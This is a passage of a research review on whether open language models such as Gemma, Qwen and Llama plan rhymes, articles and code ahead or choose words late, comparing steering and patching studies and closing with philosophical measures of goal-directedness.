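Maar and colleagues tested 23 versions of the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 32 billion weights. For each of ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night", they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines. They used 85 lines per family to calculate the steering directions and kept 20 for testing. Each model wrote 50 versions of the second line for each test line, or 1,000 per family. The researchers then steered the models between 20 pairs of families, using the layer and position where steering worked best.

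Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the original one. The clear exceptions were the models that rhymed worst without steering.

These results are hard to compare across models because the researchers multiplied every steering direction by the same number. Jacopin found that the directions were about 4 units long in Llama 3.2 1B and 116 in Gemma-2-2B. Hidden states also differ in size between models, so the lengths alone don't show which model was steered more strongly.

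Ma and Rui used patching instead. They tested five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear", and sampled 20 completions per pair. Each prompt also included the first three words of the second line. When they copied the state for "fear" into the "fright" prompt, one model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear".

Copying the last word's hidden states at every layer produced the new rhyme in 75% of completions from Llama-3.1-70B, 76% from Qwen3-32B and 85% from Gemma-3-27B. States copied from an unrelated sentence almost never produced it, so the new rhymes didn't come from disruption alone. But copying the states at every layer is nearly the same as replacing the word, so any model that can rhyme should pass this test.

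Hanna and Ameisen made a narrower change in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They had Qwen-3 32B write couplets on 43 topics and kept 985 of the first lines. The 14-billion-weight model completed about 60% of these with a perfect rhyme. When a model had rhymed a couplet correctly, they found the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, multiplied them by −3, and added the rhyme features from another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The 8- and 14-billion-weight models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

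The researchers also traced how the models use the rhyme word, and this looks more like improvisation than planning. Features that detect the approaching end of the second line make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. When the researchers suppressed these features, all but the smallest model rhymed less than 20% of the couplets they had originally rhymed correctly. When the researchers amplified the features near the start of the line, the models produced a rhyme more than two tokens early and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

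### Results at the line break

When Ma and Rui patched the line break at every layer, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 67% of completions. None of the other 13 models did so in more than 7%, including Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large. In Gemma-3-27B, patching only layer 33 of 62 gave a rate of 63%, the highest for any single layer. That estimate is rough because it comes from only five prompt pairs. The rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, and the 95% interval for the average is 48% to 78%.

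In that model, patching the last word stops working around layer 30, just as patching the line break starts to work. Ma and Rui call this a handoff and trace it to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. To test these heads, they ran the original prompt with only the last word's state replaced and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. Inserting those outputs into a normal run changed the rhyme in 57% of completions. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

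So the line break gets its rhyme information from the rhyme word. That information may be only the word's sound, in which case Gemma-3-27B could still be improvising, with the line break as its cue. Patching the MLPs at the line break never changed the rhyme, so there is no evidence from this test that the model works out a new word there. But the model could choose a word from the copied sound in a way this test would miss.

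Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break works well in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. In the latter, they found a feature that responds to words rhyming with "night". The feature is also active at the line break after a first line with that rhyme, but not after the second line, when the couplet is complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active at line breaks, and steering at the line break doesn't work in that model.

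A model with 9 billion weights uses the line break and one with 70 billion doesn't, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses it. The way the models divide text into tokens doesn't explain it either. Gemma models have a separate token for the line break, while Qwen and Llama models combine it with the comma before it. But the smaller Gemma-3 models also have the separate token, and patching it has no effect on their rhymes. Ma and Rui don't identify what makes Gemma-3-27B different.

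A failed patch at the line break doesn't prove that the model never uses the information there. Gemma-3-27B still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked its attention to either the rhyme word or the line break, but not when they blocked both. A Llama or Qwen model might also hold rhyme information at the line break but use it only when it can't attend to the rhyme word. Researchers could test this by blocking attention from the second line to the rhyme word and checking whether the model can still rhyme.

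To test whether a model represents a specific word at the line break or only a sound, Maar and colleagues tried to steer between the rhyming words "night" and "light". The prompt was a line about a forest path that seemed "quite tight". Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B, less than steering between rhyme families did. Because the two words rhyme, a copied sound can't explain any preference between them. But the researchers calculated the steering direction from first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other, so it may have represented a theme, such as darkness, instead of a choice of word.

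### Late choice in small models

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet from the Claude study to the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers isolated the features responsible for each word before "habit" and found none that both encoded a later word and met their test for precursor influence. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step.

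This is good evidence that the model didn't prepare the line as a whole, but the criteria can miss a very short plan. A plan that affected only "crunchy" would fail them, because no other word comes between it and "habit". The study also covers only one poem.

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tested Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B by changing features at each token in turn. In one poem, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth stops just before its last word, at "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected one for "around". Making this change at almost every token left the probability of "around" at about 5 in 100 million, but making it at the last token of the prompt raised the probability to 46%.

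Jacopin first presented this as a replication of the planning site in Claude, but a correction in July 2026 withdrew that part of the claim. In these models, the change worked at the token immediately before the rhyme word and had no effect at the line break, which was the site in Claude. This is consistent with the models choosing the rhyme late, but pushing a model towards "around" just before it picks a word should work whether or not it plans. In the follow-up, Jacopin injected random features into three models and found that 25 of 30 also had their largest effect at the last token.

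The lack of effect at the line break is therefore the more informative result. The July correction was partly based on the follow-up experiments, which used four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. In one experiment, Jacopin steered at the line break and let the model write the whole last line. Gemma-2-2B made "around" the first word in 703 of 720 lines, but the rhyme didn't change. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about". This experiment used features that directly promote a particular word, so they might not work as a substitute for a plan even in a model that has one.

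Jacopin's last experiment avoids this problem by not using features. It used pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line. Jacopin copied the hidden states at the line break from one poem into the other, at every layer, and Gemma-2-2B then wrote the fourth line. The model used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copied states, a difference that could easily be chance. The copied states did differ between the poems, so they contained information about the preceding word, but the model didn't use it for the rhyme.

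Gemma-2-2B kept the original rhyme in only about 30% of these lines, so it may not have been trying to rhyme in many of the others. Still, if it had planned its rhymes at the line break, the patch should have redirected far more than 11 lines. Jacopin lists three possible explanations: the models are too small to plan, they hold a plan in a form that the feature tests miss, or they improvise. The patching result is evidence against a hidden plan, at least at the line break. Jacopin considers improvisation the simplest explanation, but says the results don't refute planning.

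### Heads for rhymes and heads for facts

Jacopin also asked whether a model uses the same attention heads to rhyme and to recall facts. If it did, rhyming might be a form of recall. Jacopin proposes one pattern for both tasks, the "prolepsis" of the paper's title, in which a model commits to an answer in its lower layers and the higher layers never correct it. Committing to an answer at an early layer doesn't imply that the model chose a word several tokens ahead.

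Jacopin compared which of the 512 heads in Llama 3.2 1B changed their attention most when features were steered in the rhyming task and when the subject of a statement was replaced in the factual task. The factual task used 89 pairs of statements. Five heads were among the ten most affected in at least two of the rhyming prompts, and none of them was among the top ten in the factual task. The rhyming heads were mostly in the middle layers, and the factual ones were in higher layers.

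The lack of overlap is weak evidence that the tasks use separate machinery. If the five rhyming heads were noise, their expected overlap with the ten factual heads would be about 0.1 (5 × 10/512), so zero overlap was likely anyway. Four of the five heads recurred in the same two prompts. In another rhyming prompt, the most affected head was also the top head for facts. The interventions also differed, which may explain some of the difference between the heads.

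Maar and colleagues have somewhat better evidence from Gemma2 9B. After steering at the line break, they identified two heads that carry much of the rhyme information to the second line. In four couplets, changing only these heads reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next word. The same heads did little when the model answered simple questions, such as one whose answer is "an elephant".

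Neither comparison involves recited text, because a fact can be worded in many ways. To compare planning with recall of wording, researchers would need to look at the same heads while the model completes a famous couplet and a new one.

### Do the words in between lead to the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues used their regeneration test to find out whether models write towards their rhymes. In this test, the model supplies the last word again without seeing the first line. They set the chance level at the average rate at which the new word fell in one of the other nine rhyme families.

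All 23 models scored above chance. When the researchers steered a model towards a new rhyme, its second lines led to that rhyme about as well as its unsteered lines led to their own rhymes. So steering changed the earlier words in the line as well as the ending. In one example from Gemma-3-27B, steering towards "-ight" changed the most probable second word of a line that began with "Now".

The chance level controls for how common each rhyme is, but not for theme. First lines that end in "-ight" are often about night or light, so the steering direction may encode that theme as well as the sound, and the theme alone could raise the score.

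A model can also score above chance when many of its lines lead up poorly to the rhyme word. After a first line about a house of reddish brick, Gemma2 9B wrote "And stood for many years, a steadfast trick" and "And stood for years, a testament to stick". Both rhyme, but a writer who had planned to end on "trick" or "stick" would probably have led up to it better.

Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar test with the opposite result. In the couplet about fright, for example, steering towards the sound of "fear" might change the second line from "and hoped that dawn would end the night" to "and hoped that someone would appear". The researchers would then remove the last word from both versions of the second line, put each version after the first line, and steer towards "fear" again. If the steered version prepares for the new rhyme, it should lead to a word like "appear" more often than the original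 does.

In their couplets, the two versions produced the new rhyme equally often. The steered lines contained different words, and in the models with 8 and 14 billion weights they diverged from the original earlier than random sampling would explain. But the new words didn't suit the new rhyme any better. When the researchers turned the steering off and kept the steered words, the models returned to the original rhyme almost 60% of the time, so they could evidently still use the first line's rhyme.

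Both studies include Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights, so a difference between models is unlikely to be the main reason for the conflict. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the words between it and the rhyme were the only clue, and even slight preparation in them could raise the score. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, which is such a strong clue that slight preparation might make no visible difference. Both results could be right if the words in between hint at the rhyme but the model relies mainly on the first line.

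The best evidence of planning in open models comes from combining the regeneration test with steering at the line break. Maar and colleagues did this for Gemma2 9B and Gemma-3-27B, and the second lines led to the new rhyme about as well as they did after steering at the rhyme word. With steering at the line break, the visible cue still pointed to the old rhyme, so improvising from that cue would not explain why the lines led to the new one. The remaining worry is that steering changed the theme as well as the rhyme.

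Even in these models, the preparation may cover only part of the line. The two heads in Gemma2 9B attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they affect the next word mainly near the end of the second line. In the four couplets that the researchers examined closely, the preferred wording changed two to five words before the end of the original line.

### Comparing the verdicts

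| Study | Model | Position changed | Method | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Tokens before the rhyme word | Suppressing features | Improvisation |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Rhyme word of the first line | Steering | New rhyme and some preparation, but the cue changed too |
| Maar and colleagues | Gemma2 9B, Gemma-3-27B | Line break | Steering | Probable planning, perhaps over a short distance |
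| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | End of the first line | Changing rhyme features | New rhyme in larger models, but no clear preparation |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma-3-27B | Line break | Patching | The line break controls the rhyme; preparation not measured |
| Ma and Rui | 13 other models, up to 70B | Line break | Patching | The model relies on the visible rhyme word |
| Jacopin, earlier paper | Gemma-2-2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Every token of the prompt | Changing features | An effect only just before the rhyme, which fits late choice |
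| Jacopin, follow-up | Gemma-2-2B | Line break | Patching | No plan found |

Most of the conflict between the results disappears when they are grouped by where the model was steered. Steering at the rhyme word works in nearly every model that can rhyme, as all the explanations predict, but steering at the line break works in only two of the open models tested. Because success at the rhyme word isn't by itself evidence of planning, Maar and colleagues' claim that planning is universal depends on the regeneration scores. Those scores are above chance in every model, but they could partly reflect the subject of the poem.

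The researchers also set different standards. Maar and colleagues' test counts any preparation above chance, so a model could pass it and fail the other tests without contradiction.

### How the studies dealt with memorized text

The developers of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models keep their training data private, so none of these researchers could search it for the finished couplets. Most used newly written first lines instead. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write theirs, then tested smaller models from the same family. Related models may share training data, so those lines could contain phrases the smaller models were also trained on. Maar and colleagues, like Ma and Rui, had Claude models write their main sets of lines, which makes shared phrases less likely but doesn't rule them out.

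Nainani and colleagues reused the carrot couplet. Gemma 2 came out in 2024, before Anthropic published the couplet, so it can't have learned the lines from the Claude study. Gemma's second line also differed from Claude's. The model could still have stored "grab it" and "habit" as a rhyme pair, which would fit the finding that it chose the word late. Jacopin's four-line poems were built for the experiments, but they rhyme on common words such as "night" and "light".

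Stored rhyme pairs could explain even the positive result in Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui's examples of successful patches at the rhyme word end in "bed" for "dread", "toy" for "joy", "light" for "night", "rain" for "pain" and "appear" for "fear", which are all familiar rhymes. If the line break in Gemma-3-27B holds a copy of the sound, the model could use it at the end of the line to retrieve a stored partner. That would still be recall of a pair, with the line break as the cue instead of the rhyme word. Recall wouldn't explain a second line that leads up to the new rhyme, but Ma and Rui didn't measure whether the second lines do this.

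Steering Gemma-3-27B at the line break towards a rare rhyme, or towards an unrelated word such as "spoon", would help to rule this out. This would probably be difficult with current methods, since steering only partly controlled the choice even between "night" and "light", two very common words.

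## Set phrases, articles and code

A line of verse gives a model several words to prepare for its ending. In "an accountant", only one word comes before the target, and it can only be "a" or "an". A line of code can have more words before the target, but programmers tend to write them the same way every time. With articles and code, a model that retrieves a stored phrase will therefore often write exactly what a planning model would.

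### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested articles with 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, of which 353 require "a" and 105 require "an". Each prompt began with one completed example to show the model what kind of answer to give. They tested verbs with 360 small subtraction problems about animals, in which the model should use "is" only if one animal is left.

All the Qwen-3 models did well on nouns that take "a", but the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, did so by always writing "a". Accuracy on nouns that take "an" rose steadily with size and passed 80% at 14 billion weights. On the verbs, the two smallest models failed when the answer was "is", the 4-billion-weight model did slightly worse than chance, and the larger models were always right.

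The small models could do the subtraction, since they still gave the right number when the researchers supplied the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". Either they worked out the number only after the verb, or they had it earlier but didn't use it to choose the verb.

### From the noun to the article

To find out whether the models use the noun to choose the article, the researchers looked for features that were active at "is", just before the article. They kept features that promoted the expected noun, or that had it in at least half of the ten texts that activated them most. Where a model had chosen the right article, they set these features to zero, and where it had chosen the wrong one, they multiplied them by five. Removing the features made "an" less likely. Boosting them made it much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, while boosting randomly chosen features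 didn't help. Neither change had much effect on nouns that take "a", which seems to be the default. This is therefore evidence of planning only for the minority of nouns that take "an".

The noun could affect the article more simply if the feature direction for "accountant" happened to resemble the one that makes the model write "an". If another part of the model promoted both articles, this overlap would be enough to decide between them. Hanna and Ameisen therefore repeated the interventions while holding all other features at their original values, so that the "accountant" features could affect the output only directly. The effects were much weaker, and boosting now lowered performance as often as it raised it. This suggests that most of the influence passes through other features, probably the ones that promote "a" or "an" in general.

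This test rules out a direct link but not a memorized one. The model could have learned separately that "accountant", "engineer" and "umbrella" go with "an", and stored each pair in the connections between features.

### Is "an accountant" a single unit?

The earlier objection, that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, has some basis. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) examined words that Llama-2-7b reads as several tokens, such as "northeastern", and names like "Eiffel Tower". In both cases, information about the separate tokens faded from the hidden state at the end of the word or name. The paper suggests that the model combines the tokens into a single vocabulary item. But the finding concerns how a model reads words and names, so it doesn't show that a model writes an article and a noun as a unit.

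One of Hanna and Ameisen's results counts against the idea that the models store a phrase like "an accountant" as a single unit. When they boosted the noun features while the models continued simple stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. If the features had triggered a stored phrase, the article should have come too. The result also counts against a general tendency to work backwards from the noun to its article, although a story can often use "the" or "her" instead.

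The researchers answer the objection with the verb task, but as discussed earlier, that task doesn't rule out a stored pair such as "is 1". Two other results weaken their answer. When they supplied "is" where "are" was correct, the models with 14 and 32 billion weights tended to change the number to 1. The models that pass the test therefore link "is" closely with "1", as they would if they had learned either a stored pair or a grammatical rule. When the researchers froze the other features, the interventions worked somewhat better on verbs than on articles, so more of the link between "1" and "is" may be direct. The tasks also rely on common phrases, which a model could complete using either a rule or a long list of learned pairs.

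The tests in other languages are inconclusive. In Spanish, accuracy on nouns that take "la" never passed 60%, and changing the few relevant features had little effect. In Chinese, a particular measure word must come between a number and its noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Replacing one sentence's noun features with another's produced the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases. But the test used only ten sentences, and freezing the other features removed only about half of the effect. Direct links between nouns and their usual measure words could therefore explain much of this result.

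### Invented nouns

A model can't have memorized which article goes with a made-up noun. Kim and Lee (2026) used this idea in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* to test three models with 1 to 3 billion weights. In the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model starts from for each token, they found a direction that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from the rest. They fitted this direction only to words whose spelling matches their sound, but it correctly classified 129 of 132 exceptions, such as "hour" and "university".

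They then created 500 random embeddings that resembled those of ordinary words. From each one they removed the part along d, leaving z̃, and added back a chosen amount α:

z(α) = z̃ + αd.

Each model had to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …", with the invented word in the gap. The Chinese sentence doesn't indicate whether to use "a" or "an". As α rose from its typical value for consonants to its typical value for vowels, all three models went from preferring "a" to preferring "an".

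This is much better evidence against the stored-pair explanation than the sentence about dogs. It shows that models can apply a general rule, although they may still use stored pairs for familiar nouns. The translation task was easier in one respect, because the invented noun was already in the prompt. To complete the sentence about financial records, a model has to come up with "accountant" first.

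Kim and Lee also studied ordinary Wikipedia text. They adapted the Future Lens method to predict the word after the article from the hidden state just before the article. In the later layers, the correct word was among the top five predictions about 90% of the time. They changed only the part of the hidden state that corresponded to the predicted word's sound, and at the best layers this reversed 84% to 90% of the article choices. The models therefore seem to choose an article based on the sound of the word they predict will follow it.

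Two features of this study call for caution. Like the original Future Lens study, it used only places where the model had predicted the text correctly, which favors familiar phrases. The effect was also largest in late layers, where the model may have already chosen the article, so the change could have acted partly on that choice.

### Articles in answers to questions

Maar and colleagues steered models between pairs of answers such as "an elephant" and "a whale". They calculated the steering directions from 13 questions per noun and added them at or next to the question mark. In all 23 models, steering towards a noun made the matching article more common. It was less effective at producing the noun itself when the question strongly suggested a different noun.

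Some of these models have only a billion weights, while the smallest models in Hanna and Ameisen's study always wrote "a". The prompts may explain the difference. Maar and colleagues included both "a bicycle" and "an airplane" as examples, while Hanna and Ameisen used one random example from a set in which 77% of the nouns take "a". Maar and colleagues also selected easy questions and looked for any shift in the articles, a lower standard than choosing the right one.

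The average hidden state used for steering could contain the article as well as the animal, because every question about elephants has the answer "an elephant". Steering might then change the two separately, or change only the article and leave the model to produce a noun that fits "an".

A small test with verbs on Gemma3 27B addressed part of this problem. In one question, there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and the answer began "Now there". Steering the model towards an answer of 1 made it write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the verb alone can't explain the new number.

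But the keys question was unusual. Across all the test questions with the answer 3, steering produced "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. Steering in the opposite direction, from 1 to 3, produced "are" in 52.8% of cases but never "3". So the verb can change without the number changing to match. The model's choice of verb may depend on a separate signal for singular or plural, without the model representing the exact number.

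### Phrases in stories

Hanna and Ameisen also looked for planning over slightly longer distances. In a small minority of couplets, they had found features that promoted the rhyme word before the model was about to write it. They boosted these features while the models continued 100 openings from simple stories. They counted a continuation as a success if it contained the target word, made sense up to that point, and had new words leading up to the target. The 14-billion-weight model did best, but succeeded only about 10% of the time. The successes included "her own" as well as the earlier examples, "in the night" and "recurring dream".

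Models can complete set phrases like these without planning, because each part of the phrase leads to the next. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) describes an attention head in GPT-2 that responds to openings such as "as early" and helps to activate a neuron that predicts the closing "as". In the story experiment, by contrast, the later word influenced the earlier ones, because the researchers chose "night" and the model supplied "in the". That meets the definition of backward planning, but only over a couple of words. A stricter count would exclude successes in which the words before the target usually lead to it anyway.

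### Two programs

Nainani and colleagues applied their criteria to MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. They took 60 exercises that Gemma-2-2B could solve and found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. The others received neither label.

In one exercise, the model had to sort a list of school subjects and marks by the second value in each entry. It wrote:

```
sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])
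```

Python counts from zero, so `x[1]` is the second value, and the part after the comma makes Python sort by it. When the model was about to write the comma, a feature at "sorted" was already promoting the "1" that came eight tokens after the comma. Suppressing "1" features made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, so the program sorts by subject.

This meets the criteria for planning, but the result comes down to a single change, from a comma to a bracket. Once the model has closed the bracket, the "1" and everything leading up to it are bound to disappear. A failure to retrieve this common idiom could cause the same change. The feature was also in the model's lowest layer, where the hidden state at "sorted" could draw on earlier text only once, so the feature may reflect little more than how often "sorted" precedes this idiom.

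Another exercise asked for the nth tetrahedral number, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers:

T(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2) / 6.

The model wrote the formula for tetrahedral numbers in code as `(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6`, which gives 35 for n = 5. Before it wrote the opening bracket, features were already promoting the "2". With these features suppressed, it wrote `tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1`, which gives 5. Both the formula and recursive calls on n − 1 are standard, so the intervention may have replaced one familiar pattern with another.

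Nainani and colleagues trace the plan to a feature at the word "find", in the request to "find the nth tetrahedral number". That feature can't be part of a plan for this formula, because a hidden state can't draw on later tokens. The hidden state at "find" would be identical if the exercise had asked for the nth prime. Features at later tokens could still be part of a plan, but this example shows that a feature can meet the criteria without representing a choice about the answer.

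The paper is also inconsistent about the suppressed token, which its appendix gives as "1" instead of "2". If the appendix is right, the case should count as undecided under the paper's rules, because "1" was already in the prompt.

Some of these exercises were probably in the model's training data. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) found matches for 3.6% of MBPP's solutions in the Pile and 20.8% in the Stack, a large collection of code. Models did better on exercises when their training data contained similar solutions. *MHPP* (2024) used a different detection tool and classed 65.4% of the test exercises as contaminated. Gemma-2-2B's training data is private, so neither figure applies directly to it. But Nainani and colleagues kept only exercises that the model could solve, which probably raised the share of familiar ones.

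They also tested the version of the model without chat training. It solved all 11 of the improvised exercises but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral exercise, it had features for the correct formula and for a wrong one containing a minus sign. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the model produced the correct formula. They describe these as competing plans, but two stored formulas could compete in the same way.

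### Checks that would decide

Small changes to the sorting exercise would separate the idiom from the choice of column.

| Request | Expected code | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Sort by the second value | `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])` | The familiar idiom |
| Sort by the eighth value | `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[7])` | The same idiom with an unusual number |
| Sort by the first value | `sorted(marks)` | A case that needs no key |

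The prompt should ask for the eighth value without containing the digit 7. If the features at "sorted" still promote "1", they are part of the recalled idiom, but if they promote "7", the model has worked out the column early. A correct `x[7]` isn't enough to show this, because the model could recall the idiom with the number missing and fill it in at the end.

Researchers could then swap the target instead of suppressing it. Replacing "1" with "7" at "sorted" should change the column if the model uses the target represented there. Replacing "1" with "0" is a better test of backward planning, because Python sorts by the first value by default and the model can close the bracket without writing a key. Some programmers write `key=lambda x: x[0]` anyway, so researchers would first need to check how often the model does this without intervention.

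For the formula, researchers could describe in words a calculation that has no standard name, such as multiplying n by the number three above it and the number eight above it. The model would be unlikely to have stored the resulting line of code. If features for "8" were active at the opening bracket, and replacing them with features for "6" changed the 8 in the formula to a 6, recall of a stored formula would be a poor explanation.

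The next step for articles is to combine invented nouns with definitions. A prompt could contain the entry "Orlin: someone who repairs kites" among several others, then end with "Someone who repairs kites is". The model would have to find the right noun before choosing the article, and it couldn't have stored the noun and its definition during training.

Rare noun phrases would test whether the article depends on the noun or on the word right after the article. "A retired accountant" and "an itinerant accountant" contain the same noun but need different articles. Researchers could prompt the model with examples that include an adjective, then boost the "accountant" features just before the article. If the model has stored "an accountant" as a unit, this should push it towards "an" in both phrases. If the article depends on the sound of the next word, boosting the features for "retired" or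 "itinerant" should affect it more.

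## What the distinction means for claims about agency

When Anthropic published its study of the carrot couplet, TIME reported that the finding contradicted a common view of AI models as sophisticated autocomplete, and asked how much further ahead they might be able to plan. A model can prepare a rhyme without having any aim that outlasts the line, so the finding doesn't show that models have aims of their own. Reaching that conclusion would take several more steps, and each needs its own evidence.

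### From a later word to a lasting aim

1. The model's hidden states represent a later word.
2. That representation controls what the model writes.
3. When researchers swap the word for another, the model rebuilds the path to it.
4. The model chooses means for an end. It takes a step because the step leads to the end, and tries something else if that step won't work.
5. The model keeps the same end across different tasks and conversations.

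The rhyme studies reach the third step at best. Many models represent the coming rhyme, and in Gemma-3-27B the hidden state at the line break also controls that rhyme. The evidence that a model rebuilds the line comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku and, less certainly, from Gemma2 9B and Gemma-3-27B.

Steering experiments change the target word and check whether the words leading to it change too. To test the fourth step, researchers would instead keep the target fixed and make it harder to reach. They could inject "green" at the line break and force the second line to open with words that suit it badly, such as "The coal mine". A model that is writing towards "green" should find another way to reach it. The target has to be injected because a model can always recover a natural rhyme by looking back at the first line.

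One of the Python exercises that Nainani and colleagues studied comes close to this step. Gemma-2-2B had to write a program that forms the largest possible number from a list of digits. Its solution sorted the digits, and a feature promoting "sort" was active before it wrote the first word of that code. When the researchers suppressed "sort", the model began with `max_num =` instead, never sorted the digits, and failed the tests. Sorting is a means to the largest number, but without it the model didn't find another method that worked. This is only weak evidence against the fourth step, because such a small model may not know another method. Sorting is also the standard solution, so the model may have recalled it.

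The rhyme studies provide no evidence about the fifth step, since a plan to end a line on "rabbit" ends with the line. Hanna and Ameisen also think planning in the Qwen-3 models is piecemeal. The models use different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and may learn to plan for one but not the other. So these models show no sign of a general planner that could serve any aim, although larger models may differ.

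### Plans as commitments

Plans are central to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of agency. In *Rational Planning Agency*, he says that partial plans settle questions about the future, raise the problem of how to carry them out, and then filter the possible solutions and guide action. Someone who decides to be in Boston on Friday still has to work out how to get there, but can ignore Saturday's trains. According to a review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman also holds that a person needs a special reason to drop a plan and must be able to carry out all their plans together. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies this account to AI systems and distinguishes a desire, which is for a state the agent may prefer, from an intention, which commits the agent to a course of action and narrows its later choices.

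The "rabbit" features in Haiku have some of these properties. They leave most of the line's wording open, and they make phrases such as "like a" that lead to the ending more likely. But Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, and a line can't end on both. It may therefore have had two candidates without having chosen between them.

Nobody has tested whether such a plan is stable. The model can keep using the hidden state at the line break when it computes later tokens, but it may give that state less weight as the line develops. Researchers could insert a word in the middle of the line that makes a different rhyme slightly easier. If the model kept to "rabbit", that would look like a commitment. If it switched at once, the earlier representation would be better described as one influence among several. The new rhyme should be only slightly easier, because a sensible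 poet with a plan would also change it for a much better rhyme.

### When it helps to describe a system as having goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett sets a less demanding standard. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarizes his view: we are justified in ascribing goals and other mental states to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. Dennett called this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance.

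*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to achieve or as rankings of such states. It argues that many AI systems are agents on these definitions. It answers the objection that this is only a useful way of talking by arguing that, if Dennett is right, the usefulness is good evidence that the systems really are agents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) disagrees, concluding that there is no strong evidence that language models have the forms of agency that people attribute to them. It points out that even if a model's words refer to things in the world, as one theory holds, this doesn't show that the model refers to them intentionally.

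The difference between recall and planning matters even on Dennett's view, which concerns prediction and not what happens inside the model, because the two explanations make different predictions. Suppose someone says that a model wants to end its line on "are" after "Twinkle, twinkle, little star". This predicts the ending correctly, but so does the simpler statement that the model is reciting a nursery rhyme. The simpler statement also predicts the other words in the line, and it predicts that the model may still write "are" if "star" is changed to "moon". Describing the model as having a goal is useful only if it predicts something that describing it as reciting stored text does not.

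### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice D in a situation S, their measure is

MEG = E[log π(D | S)] − log(1/m),

where m is the number of options, E is an average over what the system actually does, and π is the best prediction available on the assumption that the system pursues the goal with some level of competence. (MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.) In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction is then 80% for the side with the cheese, so the first term is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69. The mouse therefore scores 0.19, compared with 0.69 for one that always finds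 the cheese and zero for one that moves at random.

MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model this way against its own text would not be very insightful. If a system always responds in the same way, we can say its goal was to do exactly what it did, and that goal will predict its behavior perfectly. A model that recites a nursery rhyme without fail would get the highest possible score for "wanting" to write it. They suggest that we might distinguish true goals from spurious ones by checking whether the goals still predict behavior after the situation changes. Altering a prompt can expose recall in the same way. They add that methods for looking inside a model could have advantages here, but are still at an early stage.

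Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities. Their formula is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average performance, R₀ is the performance of random choices, and R* is what the model could achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose that a model rhymes 60% of couplets, that it could rhyme 90% with full use of what it knows, and that random words would rhyme 1% of the time. Its score would be 59/89, or about 0.66.

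In their experiments, models had to build towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. Every model took more measurements per block when measuring was the whole task than when it was the first step in building something. One model did better when told to "really go for it", but still fell short of what its abilities allowed. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

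This measure doesn't separate planning from improvisation, because a model that picks its rhymes at the last moment could score 1. It can also count repetition as persistence. Everitt and colleagues used the number of measurements as a second sign of goal-directedness, but weaker models sometimes got stuck measuring the same block over and over. They also tested only goals they set in the prompt, whereas the hidden goals people worry about are ones a model acquired in training.

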